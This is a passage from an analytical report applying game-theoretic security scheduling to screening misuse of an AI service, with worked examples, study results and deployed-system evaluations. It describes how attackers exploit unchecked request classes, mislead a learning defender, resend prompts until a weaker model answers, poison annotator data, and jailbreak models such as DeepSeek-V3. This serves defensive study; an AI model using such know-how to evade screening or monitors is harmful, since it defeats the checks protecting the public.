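where $U_i$ is his expected payoff from that option. In the running example this is $v_i(1-c_i)$. The precision parameter $\lambda$ measures how well he chooses. At zero he picks at random, and as it grows his choice approaches the best response. A mistake that costs him little is more common than an expensive one.

The table shows the expected harm under three ways of using the 20,000 checks. The last column uses the best coverage against attackers with a precision of 0.76, a value Yang and colleagues estimated from earlier experiments. This allocation covers 57.7% of H and 10.6% of M.

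| Precision | All checks on H | Equalising rule | Best plan for precision 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 3.81 | 3.53 |
| 0.36 | 4.81 | 4.80 | 4.48 |
| 0.76 | 5.83 | 5.13 | 4.93 |
| 1 | 5.95 | 5.19 | 5.05 |
| Perfect choice | 6.00 | 5.22 | 5.37 |

When precision is zero, attackers spread equally over H, M and L, so the provider does best to protect the class where a successful attack does the most harm. Checking all of H beats the equalising rule when precision is below about 0.36. Above that, too many attackers choose M, which is unguarded.

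The plan in the last column moves about 2,000 checks from M to H compared with the equalising rule. Attackers who make mistakes still sometimes ask in H after it has become their worse option, so the extra checks there stop some of them. This plan does better than the equalising rule up to a precision of about 1.7, and against perfect choosers it loses only 0.15. The gain is also small, about 0.2 at a precision of 0.76, so a provider that knows nothing about its attackers' precision gives up little by staying with the equalising rule.

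Quantal response's predictions depend on how the provider divides requests into classes, which is a weakness when the model is used for request screening. If the provider split L into ten classes worth 1 each, the model would predict more attackers there simply because there are more options. Predicted harm under the equalising rule at a precision of 0.76 would fall from 5.13 to 4.51, even though the attackers had not changed. The precision also depends on the unit of harm, so doubling every payoff halves the precision that gives the same predictions.

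### Experiments with people as attackers

Yang's group tested such models with an online game. Players saw eight gates, three of them guarded, and chose one to open. The screen showed the probability that a guard stood behind each gate, the reward for opening it if it was unguarded and the penalty for getting caught. The researchers recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them according to their results. At least 80 people played each of 70 games, which combined seven sets of payoffs with ten defender strategies.

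Strategies designed for quantal response attackers did significantly better for the defender than the one designed for perfectly rational attackers in six of the seven sets of payoffs. They beat COBRA in five sets, and in all seven they beat a strategy that assumes the attacker always picks whatever is worst for the defender. Prospect theory is a psychological model in which people overestimate small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. Strategies designed for attackers who follow it exactly did worse than those designed for quantal response.

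The rival strategies failed mostly on options that seemed too bad for anyone to choose. In one game, a gate offered a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, and COBRA guarded it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time. In a follow-up experiment, more than 10% of players chose the least guarded gate in two games where this caused the defender a large loss. A variant of the model that gives extra weight to the least guarded option did significantly better in those games. Under the equalising rule, L is the least guarded class, but attackers drawn to it do little damage.

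An alternative to planning around a model of the attacker is to limit the damage from the attacker's mistakes without predicting them. A method called MATCH caps the defender's loss from a mistake at a multiple of the attacker's own loss. In earlier tests on more than 100 sets of payoffs, MATCH beat quantal response even when the researchers had a lot of data for estimating the precision.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded by changing what attackers are assumed to care about. In their version, people don't multiply probabilities by payoffs. They add up the features they see on the screen:

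$$\hat U_i = w_1 c_i + w_2 R_i + w_3 P_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the coverage, $R_i$ the reward and $P_i$ the penalty (a negative number). The formula for $q_i$ then uses $\hat U_i$ in place of the expected payoff, with the precision set to 1. The weights estimated from 33 players were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. One more point of reward therefore made up for only about four percentage points of extra coverage. This model fitted players' choices in 51% of 100 test games, and ordinary quantal response fitted them in 8%.

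The study covered 547 people and 11,102 games. Against online workers, the new model's strategy did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and significantly worse in one. When the researchers gave MATCH the same description of attackers and tuned it, the new strategy did significantly better in five sets and worse in three. In a larger game with 24 gates and nine guards, it did significantly better than the original MATCH in eight sets and worse in three. After the researchers re-estimated the weights from players of the larger game, it did better in eleven and worse in one.

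Twenty-seven current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit also took part as stand-ins for professional attackers. The estimated precision was 0.91 for these experts and 0.77 for online workers, so the experts chose somewhat better but still far from perfectly. The new model's strategy did better than the strategy for perfectly rational attackers in all 22 sets of payoffs, even though its weights were fitted to online workers' choices. It had a modest advantage over MATCH, doing better in six sets and worse in three.

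In the running example, the online workers' weights predict that attackers facing the equalising rule would choose H 8% of the time, M 58% and L 33%. The heavy coverage of H would deter most of them from choosing it, and expected harm would be 3.82. If the provider put all its checks on H, expected harm would rise to 5.32, so that policy would be worse even against cautious attackers.

These players all saw the exact coverage, made quick decisions for small sums and got no feedback until the end. A misuser on an AI service has less information and more time, and he can ask a model to work out his best option. The experiments are good evidence that people shown the same numbers do not choose like the attacker in the basic model, but weak evidence for any particular precision or set of weights outside the game. The US Coast Guard nevertheless used quantal response in its system for planning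 port patrols.

### Learning from repeated attacks

A provider that faces many attacks can try to learn what attackers want instead of assuming it. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) recommends this because a computed strategy is only as good as the payoffs used to compute it.

The simplest case is a single kind of attacker who always best-responds. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* shows that a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's payoffs can find the best commitment by trying different coverages and watching how the attacker reacts. In the example with attacker payoffs of 7 and 8, the provider can divide its checks between H and M, see where the misuse appears, and move checks there. Each round halves the range that could contain the point at which attackers switch, so after ten rounds the provider knows that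 point to within about 0.1 percentage points of coverage in H. At that point attackers are indifferent, with 88.9% of H and 77.8% of M unchecked. Success in H must therefore be worth 77.8/88.9, or seven-eighths, as much to them as success in M, and the provider needs no other information to divide its checks between the two.

Attackers who make mistakes don't switch classes at a single point, but the provider can still estimate their preferences from how often they choose each class. De Nittis and Trovò describe a way to do this with only three different coverage policies. Under quantal response, the log of the ratio of attacks on two classes equals the difference between the classes' values to the attacker. If each value is a linear function of coverage, that difference has three unknowns, the two slopes and the gap between the values at zero coverage, and three policies give three equations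 to solve for them. The method needs enough attacks on every class under every policy to measure the ratios.

When several types of attacker arrive in an unpredictable order, the provider can aim to do nearly as well as the best single policy in hindsight. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who knows what each possible type wants but not which will come next. For each type, the possible coverages divide into regions within which that type always chooses the same target. Where one region from each type overlaps, every type's choice is fixed and the defender's payoff is linear in coverage, so the best coverage in that overlap lies at a corner or very close to one. The defender therefore needs to consider only a finite list of policies, and a standard learning algorithm can give more weight to those that would have done well so far.

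The list can be extremely long. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a faster algorithm whose average shortfall per attack is at most $2\sqrt{k/T}$, for $k$ types and $T$ attacks, when payoffs range from 0 to 1. On the running example's scale of 0 to 10, two types and 1,000 attacks give a shortfall of up to 0.9, which is more than the difference between the equalising rule and putting all checks on H. Lowering this bound to 0.3 takes about 9,000 attacks. At 20 attacks a day, that would take more than a year, and attackers' aims and methods would probably change in that time.

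The 2026 paper *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* relaxes another assumption of the earlier work, that one attacker with a fixed capacity arrives in each round. Misuse of an AI service is more likely to come in waves, for example after someone publishes a working jailbreak.

Attackers also learn from success and failure. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises models that use past attacks but ignore this learning. In experiments that De Nittis and Trovò summarise, people who had succeeded tended to choose similar targets in the next round, and people who had failed tended to avoid them. The resulting model scores each kind of target by successes minus failures, divided by the total number of attempts, and averages the scores over all rounds so far. For example, eight successes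 and two failures in one round give a score of 0.6. In the model, coverage deters attackers less from kinds of target with higher scores.

A more calculating attacker can deliberately mislead the defender. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who accept a worse result now to influence what the defender learns. Suppose a group wants pathogen help and spends a month sending obvious misuse in M. If the provider concludes that attackers want only M and moves all its checks there, a request in H is certain to succeed and brings the group 10 instead of 5.22. With replacement accounts at 0.1 each, the group could lose 47 of them in the deception and still come out ahead after a single request in H.

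*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) calls the usual assumption of a truthful attacker overoptimistic. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating a deceptive attacker as a short-sighted one who sometimes makes mistakes, and using a learning method that tolerates such mistakes. Reacting slowly to each new piece of evidence also helps, because an attacker who has to wait longer for the benefit has less reason to deceive. However, the defender then learns more slowly about honest changes in what attackers want.

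### Misuse that the provider never sees

A defender learns best from attacks when it sees all of them. An airport finds out when an attack succeeds, but a successful misuse request can look like any other request in the logs, so an AI provider learns mainly from the attempts its checks catch.

If deep checks miss some attempts, the provider's records will over-represent the kinds of attempts the checks catch best. Suppose half of all attempts use a disguise, and a deep check catches 80% of plain attempts and 20% of disguised ones. Four out of five detected attempts will then be plain. A model built on these records would lead the provider to prepare for attackers who don't use disguises. The provider can estimate the two catch rates by sending its own test attempts, but only for disguises it already knows.

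No correction is possible for a class that receives no checks. Under the equalising rule, ordinary quantal response at a precision of 0.76 predicts that 2% of attackers choose L, while the weights from the online game predict 33%. The provider could compare the two predictions by moving 1,000 checks a day to L, which would raise worst-case harm only from 5.22 to 5.28, but the results would come slowly. L receives 900,000 requests a day, so even if a third of 20 daily attempts were there, those checks would find one about every four and a half months.

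## Evidence from deployed security games and proposals for AI

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began planning checkpoints with a security game in 2007. Federal air marshals, the US Coast Guard and wildlife rangers later adopted similar systems. The table draws on two accounts by the systems' developers: Tambe (2022), in *Game Theory and Security*, and Perrault and colleagues.

| System | What it scheduled | Measure of success | Reported result |
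|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR, Los Angeles airport, from 2007 | Road checkpoints and dog patrols | Seizures before and after | More drugs and firearms found |
| IRIS, Federal Air Marshal Service, from 2009 | Marshals' trips on flights | Six-month comparison with expert schedulers | Better schedules than the experts' |
| PROTECT, US Coast Guard, 2011–2017 | Port patrols and ferry escorts | The defender's modelled payoff before and after | 350% increase in Boston |
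| Los Angeles trains, 2013 | Fare inspections | 21-day field trial | Significantly more evaders caught |
| PAWS, wildlife parks | Ranger patrols | Snares found in areas with high and low predicted risk | Ten times as many per kilometre in high-risk areas |

### What the evaluations measured

ARMOR gave each combination of posts a probability, such as 17% for dogs at Terminals 2, 5 and 6 at 8 a.m., and drew the day's schedule from these probabilities. The police used it for ten years. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) write that the police reported more arrests for drug violations and concealed firearms after introducing it. In January 2009 alone, they found firearms six times, including 16 handguns on one occasion. Tambe calls this before-and-after comparison "not controlled", so other changes at the airport may explain part of the increase. The people caught were probably ordinary offenders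 who had not studied the patrols, so their arrests are weak evidence of how a terrorist who had studied the patrols would fare.

The evaluations of IRIS and PROTECT compared schedules. This was difficult for IRIS, since 20 marshals can be assigned among 1,000 flights in about 10⁴¹ ways. Tambe cites a report by GAO, the congressional auditor, for the result.

PROTECT's 350% is an increase in the defender's expected payoff, which depends on the game's own payoffs and its assumptions about the attacker. An AI provider that replaced uniform checking with the equalising rule could similarly report that worst-case harm had fallen from 9.80 to 5.22 without observing any attackers. If the model is right, such a figure measures how much better the new schedule is. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in the port without adding boats or crews. Less predictable patrols may have found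 more of it, or there may have been more to find.

The trial on Los Angeles trains is better evidence, because fare evaders are common enough to count. The first game-based schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, who then couldn't follow the rest of the plan. The researchers rebuilt the model to allow for interruptions and compared its schedules, under identical conditions, with a baseline that used expert advice. The new patrols made more captures, gave more warnings and found more violations per half hour. However, the trial lasted only 21 days, which gave evaders little time to change their habits, so it mainly measured how well the schedules found people who had not adapted to them.

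PAWS depends more on prediction than the other systems. It uses patrol records to predict where poachers are likely to set snares, then plans the patrols that should find the most. An early version was only partly successful because rangers find few snares relative to the size of a park and miss others. A later version trains a separate classifier for each level of patrol effort, so that it doesn't treat a barely searched area as safe.

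The tenfold difference comes from an eight-month test in 27 areas. The result supports the predictions but doesn't test the game, because rangers would have found the same difference even if poachers never reacted to patrols. Tambe also reports that rangers in a Cambodian sanctuary found 521 snares a month with PAWS in 2019, up from 101 a month in 2018. Better-chosen routes, more patrolling or more poaching could each explain that increase.

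Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, warn that the usual computer science tests, such as run time and proofs of optimality, may be largely irrelevant for systems like these. A fast algorithm also won't necessarily be used. Tambe's group could place 15 checkpoints on a network of 20,000 roads in under 20 minutes, and presented the method to India's national police academy in 2016. Tambe concluded that the researchers had not worked closely enough with the police to build trust.

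### Why years without an attack are weak evidence

Attacks on airports are so rare that a quiet period is likely whether or not the schedule is good. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average, and a game-based schedule halves that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is 61% without the schedule and 78% with it. Someone who gave the schedule a 50% chance of working should raise that to only 56% after ten quiet years. A quiet record would be 20 times as likely with a working schedule as with a useless one only after about 120 years.

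Even that calculation assumes that nothing else changed. Better intelligence or fewer people planning attacks would also produce quiet years.

### The claim of $100 million in savings

Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government over $100 million, and cite two cost-benefit studies. Both studies belong to a series of evaluations by CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California that had also developed ARMOR and PROTECT. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues summarise the series in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (2022).

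| System | Cost | Median estimate of net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |

The total is about $594 million, so "over $100 million" is a cautious summary if the IRIS estimate is right. Without IRIS, the total is only about $64 million.

Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, shows how the team calculated the ARMOR figure. The base case assumes that the airport needed two patrol teams instead of four for the same level of security. With a quarter of the work at overtime rates, this saves about $3.03 million a year. More drug and weapon seizures add $145,000, so 95% of the benefit depends on the staffing assumption. The drug figure also appears to be wrong, since 15 more seizures at $1,000 each come to $15,000 and the table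 lists $130,000, but this hardly affects the total.

The estimated saving from ARMOR does not include any benefit from preventing attacks. If the police kept all four teams and used ARMOR to make them less predictable, almost all of the calculated saving would disappear, even if the airport became safer.

The PROTECT estimate covers six years of past use and four of expected future use. Tambe dates the system to 2011–2017, so the expected use probably did not happen. If the benefits were spread evenly over the ten years, the first six would account for about $21 million.

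*Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), one of the two studies that Kim and colleagues cite, estimates a median total benefit of $385 million for ten products, with a range of $54 million to $877 million. Most of that is unrelated to security games, since in Maya's table $256 million of it comes from a model that predicts coastal flooding.

The IRIS estimate is the most important and the hardest to check. The other cited study, *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), covers airport patrols and air marshals on international flights. It finds that analysts can value a relative increase in security without knowing the absolute level if they assume the agency behaves rationally.

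Valuing scheduling software by the cost of the extra marshals it replaces presumably assumes that the agency spends a sensible amount on marshals, so its last dollar buys about a dollar's worth of safety. Software that makes the same marshals 5% more effective is then worth roughly what 5% more marshals would cost. But Stewart and Mueller, in the *Journal of Transportation Security*, find that air marshals are not cost-effective. If they are right, the agency was paying more for marshals than the safety was worth, and this method would overvalue any improvement in scheduling.

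The evidence therefore supports a large benefit from IRIS only under a disputed assumption. But the software was cheap enough that its benefit would have exceeded its cost even if CREATE had overestimated that benefit a hundredfold.

### Three proposals for AI

Kim and colleagues, including Tambe, cite this record as a reason to expect that security games can also help with AI safety. Their paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas and includes no equilibrium computations or experiments.

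The first proposal is to audit the human judgements that developers use to train models. The developer commits in advance to an auditing policy, and an attacker who works as an annotator then chooses which judgements to corrupt. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1–5% of such data meaningfully changed a model's outputs. They point out that the developer has time to discard or relabel suspicious items, because the attacker has to submit the data before the developer uses it. To set the payoffs, the developer would have to estimate how much each item changes the model's behaviour, even when annotators collude and the data change over time.

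The second proposal is for testing a model before release. The targets are fields such as coding, medicine and law, and the resources are human experts and weaker models that act as reviewers. Coding errors may be frequent but mild, while medical errors may be rarer and more harmful. The game decides how much reviewing each field gets, and the reviewers then look for failures within it. Kim and colleagues name several obstacles:

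- The payoffs have to reflect rare disasters as well as average errors.
- Human and automated reviewers make different kinds of mistakes, and no common model covers both.
- Many tasks consist of several steps, so it is unclear what counts as one target.
- Developers have little data from which to learn how attackers choose.

The third proposal concerns deployment and treats the stronger models as the scarce resource. A provider has several models that differ in ability, reliability, speed and cost, but it cannot send every task to the best one because of computing costs, limits on delay and usage quotas. The defender decides which model, or team of models, handles each task, such as writing code or processing sensitive data, and attackers look for the tasks left to weaker models.

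In a hypothetical example, a strong model can take 1,000 requests a day and a weaker model handles the rest. A malicious prompt succeeds 10% of the time against the strong model and 50% of the time against the weaker one. Each day there are 1,000 requests to process sensitive data, where a successful malicious prompt does 10 units of harm, and 4,000 requests to write code, where it does 6.

| Use of the strong model | Expected harm, sensitive data | Expected harm, code | Worst-case harm |
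|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| All sensitive-data requests | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 56.5% of sensitive-data requests and 10.9% of code requests | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 |

The last row applies the equalising rule again, with the strong model as a check that stops most attempts. This assumes that each attacker tries only once. If an attacker can resend a prompt until the weaker model receives it, the 50% rate eventually applies.

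Kim and colleagues also let the adversary stand for "nature", meaning the worst failure that could happen without an attacker. This use of the game is doubtful because ranking tasks by expected harm works better for accidents. If nearly all failures in the example were accidents in processing sensitive data, the second row would be the best policy.

They name three obstacles to the deployment proposal. First, the system has to make decisions in real time at large scale, which may require game models with several stages instead of a single move by each side. Second, nobody knows in advance how often each AI model fails at each task, so the provider has to learn these rates while allocating requests. Third, the range of tasks is open-ended, a problem made worse by failures that appear only when several AI models interact. They call for empirical testbeds that capture how real AI systems behave.

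### A game against jailbreaks

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) reports experiments, but on a different game. The paper models a jailbreak attempt, a conversation in which an attacker tries to make a model break its safety rules. In each round, the defender commits to accepting, rejecting or redirecting the request, and the attacker sees the response before writing the next prompt. A successful jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both zero.

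The full game has far too many possible prompts to solve. Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, simulates how an attacker might continue from the current prompt. It stores prompts that led to real or simulated jailbreaks and blocks new prompts that are very similar. They say a conversation is in local equilibrium when the current prompt fails and the average success rate of nearby variations would be no higher than a small tolerance.

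In the main test, an automated attacker that learned from its successes could send a fixed number of queries to the model DeepSeek-V3. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Queries | Jailbreaks without the defence | Jailbreaks with the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |

With 100 queries against three other models, the defence reduced jailbreaks by 20% for Llama 3.1, 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Qwen-Plus. But an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer still gets it quickly if about a fifth of his queries succeed, and the defence became less effective as the number of queries grew.

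Han and Zhu argue that the defence is well targeted because it blocked few prompts. But they counted blocks during attacks and report no test on harmless requests, so it is unclear how many ordinary users the defence would refuse. Their payoffs don't include a penalty for such refusals either, so a defender who rejected every prompt would always get zero, the best possible result in their game.

The game also has no limit on checking, so it can't show how to allocate scarce deep checks. Simulating possible continuations takes additional model responses for each prompt that the defence lets through. A provider with a million daily requests could probably run these simulations for only a few selected requests.

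### Physical security and AI requests compared

Of the deployed security games, those for airports and ports are in some respects the least like AI screening, and those for fare inspection and wildlife protection are closer to it.

| | Airports, flights and ports | Fares and wildlife | AI requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Very few | Many; rangers in one Ugandan park remove over 1,000 snares a year | Possibly many, among far more harmless requests |
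| Speed of adaptation | Time for surveillance and planning | Minutes where passengers share inspectors' positions, probably longer for poachers | Seconds to rewrite a prompt |
| Stability of payoffs | Buildings and passenger numbers change slowly | Animals and traffic shift with the season and the hour | Can change with every new model |
| Ability to see failures | A successful attack is obvious | Rangers miss some snares | A successful request can look ordinary |
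| Cost of a wrong stop | Usually a delay | A delay or a wasted patrol | A refused answer or a lost account |

More attempts let an AI provider compare policies in weeks instead of decades. The provider can also learn how attackers behave, as the developers of PAWS did. But more attempts also give attackers more chances to learn.

Fast adaptation by attackers does little harm to the random draw, but it quickly outdates the rest of the model, above all the list of attack methods and the rates at which checks detect them. A provider may have to remeasure its classifier's detection rate whenever a new jailbreak spreads.

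The experts who set the payoffs at Los Angeles airport had detailed data on passengers at different times of day. An AI provider's harm ratings are less durable, because releasing a more capable model would immediately make some of them too low.

The most difficult difference is probably in how defenders learn about failures. After an attack, an airport knows roughly where its defence failed, but an AI provider may never connect a harmful event with an answer its model gave months earlier, so its payoff estimates can stay wrong for a long time. Rangers have a milder form of this problem, which PAWS addresses by accounting for patrol effort. The same remedy applies directly to AI, so a provider should treat the risk from a class of requests with few checks and no detected misuse as unknown.

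Screening also affects innocent people differently in the two settings. An airport search delays an innocent passenger, but he can usually still fly. A deep check that runs while the model writes can inconvenience an innocent user less, but if it wrongly flags him, he loses the answer and possibly his account.

### What a provider would have to measure

To run the model with all the extensions described so far, a provider would need the following quantities.

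| Quantity | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per class and hour | Count them in the logs | Sudden growth or deliberate floods |
| Harm value of each class | Have experts grade what the model's answers make possible | Judgement, and new models |
| Sensitivity of each check to each attack method | Send test attacks | Methods that nobody has listed |
| Success rate of disguises, and the usefulness of the answers they get | Send disguised test requests and grade the answers | Disguises keep improving |
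| False positive rate and harm of a wrongful block | Review a random sample of blocked requests | Comparing a refused student with a successful misuser |
| Number of attackers, and the share who adapt | Audit random requests in every class | Very few cases per audit |
| Attacker's loss when caught | Find out what replacement and verified accounts cost | Prices differ between attackers |
| Attacker's payoff from other models | Give the same tasks to those models | Better models keep appearing |
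| Response of misuse to coverage | Change the coverage and compare | Attackers take time to react |

The provider can get the first quantity from its records and several others by testing its systems. The last requires a field trial, for which the Los Angeles train experiment is a useful but incomplete template.

Suppose 20 adaptive attackers a day each make one attempt in the running example. Once they have adjusted to the policy, uniform checking catches about 0.4 of them a day. The equalising rule catches about 3.5 a day if they split their attempts between H (pathogen questions) and M (questions about breaking into networks) in the proportions calculated earlier. Three weeks under each policy would be enough to see the difference in the number caught.

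But that number can favour the wrong policy. Suppose all 20 attackers start in H and take a month to notice a change in the checks. If the provider moves every check to H, it will catch all 20 every day of a three-week trial, the best result possible. About a week after the trial ends, the attackers will move to M, where the provider no longer checks anything, so it will record no misuse.
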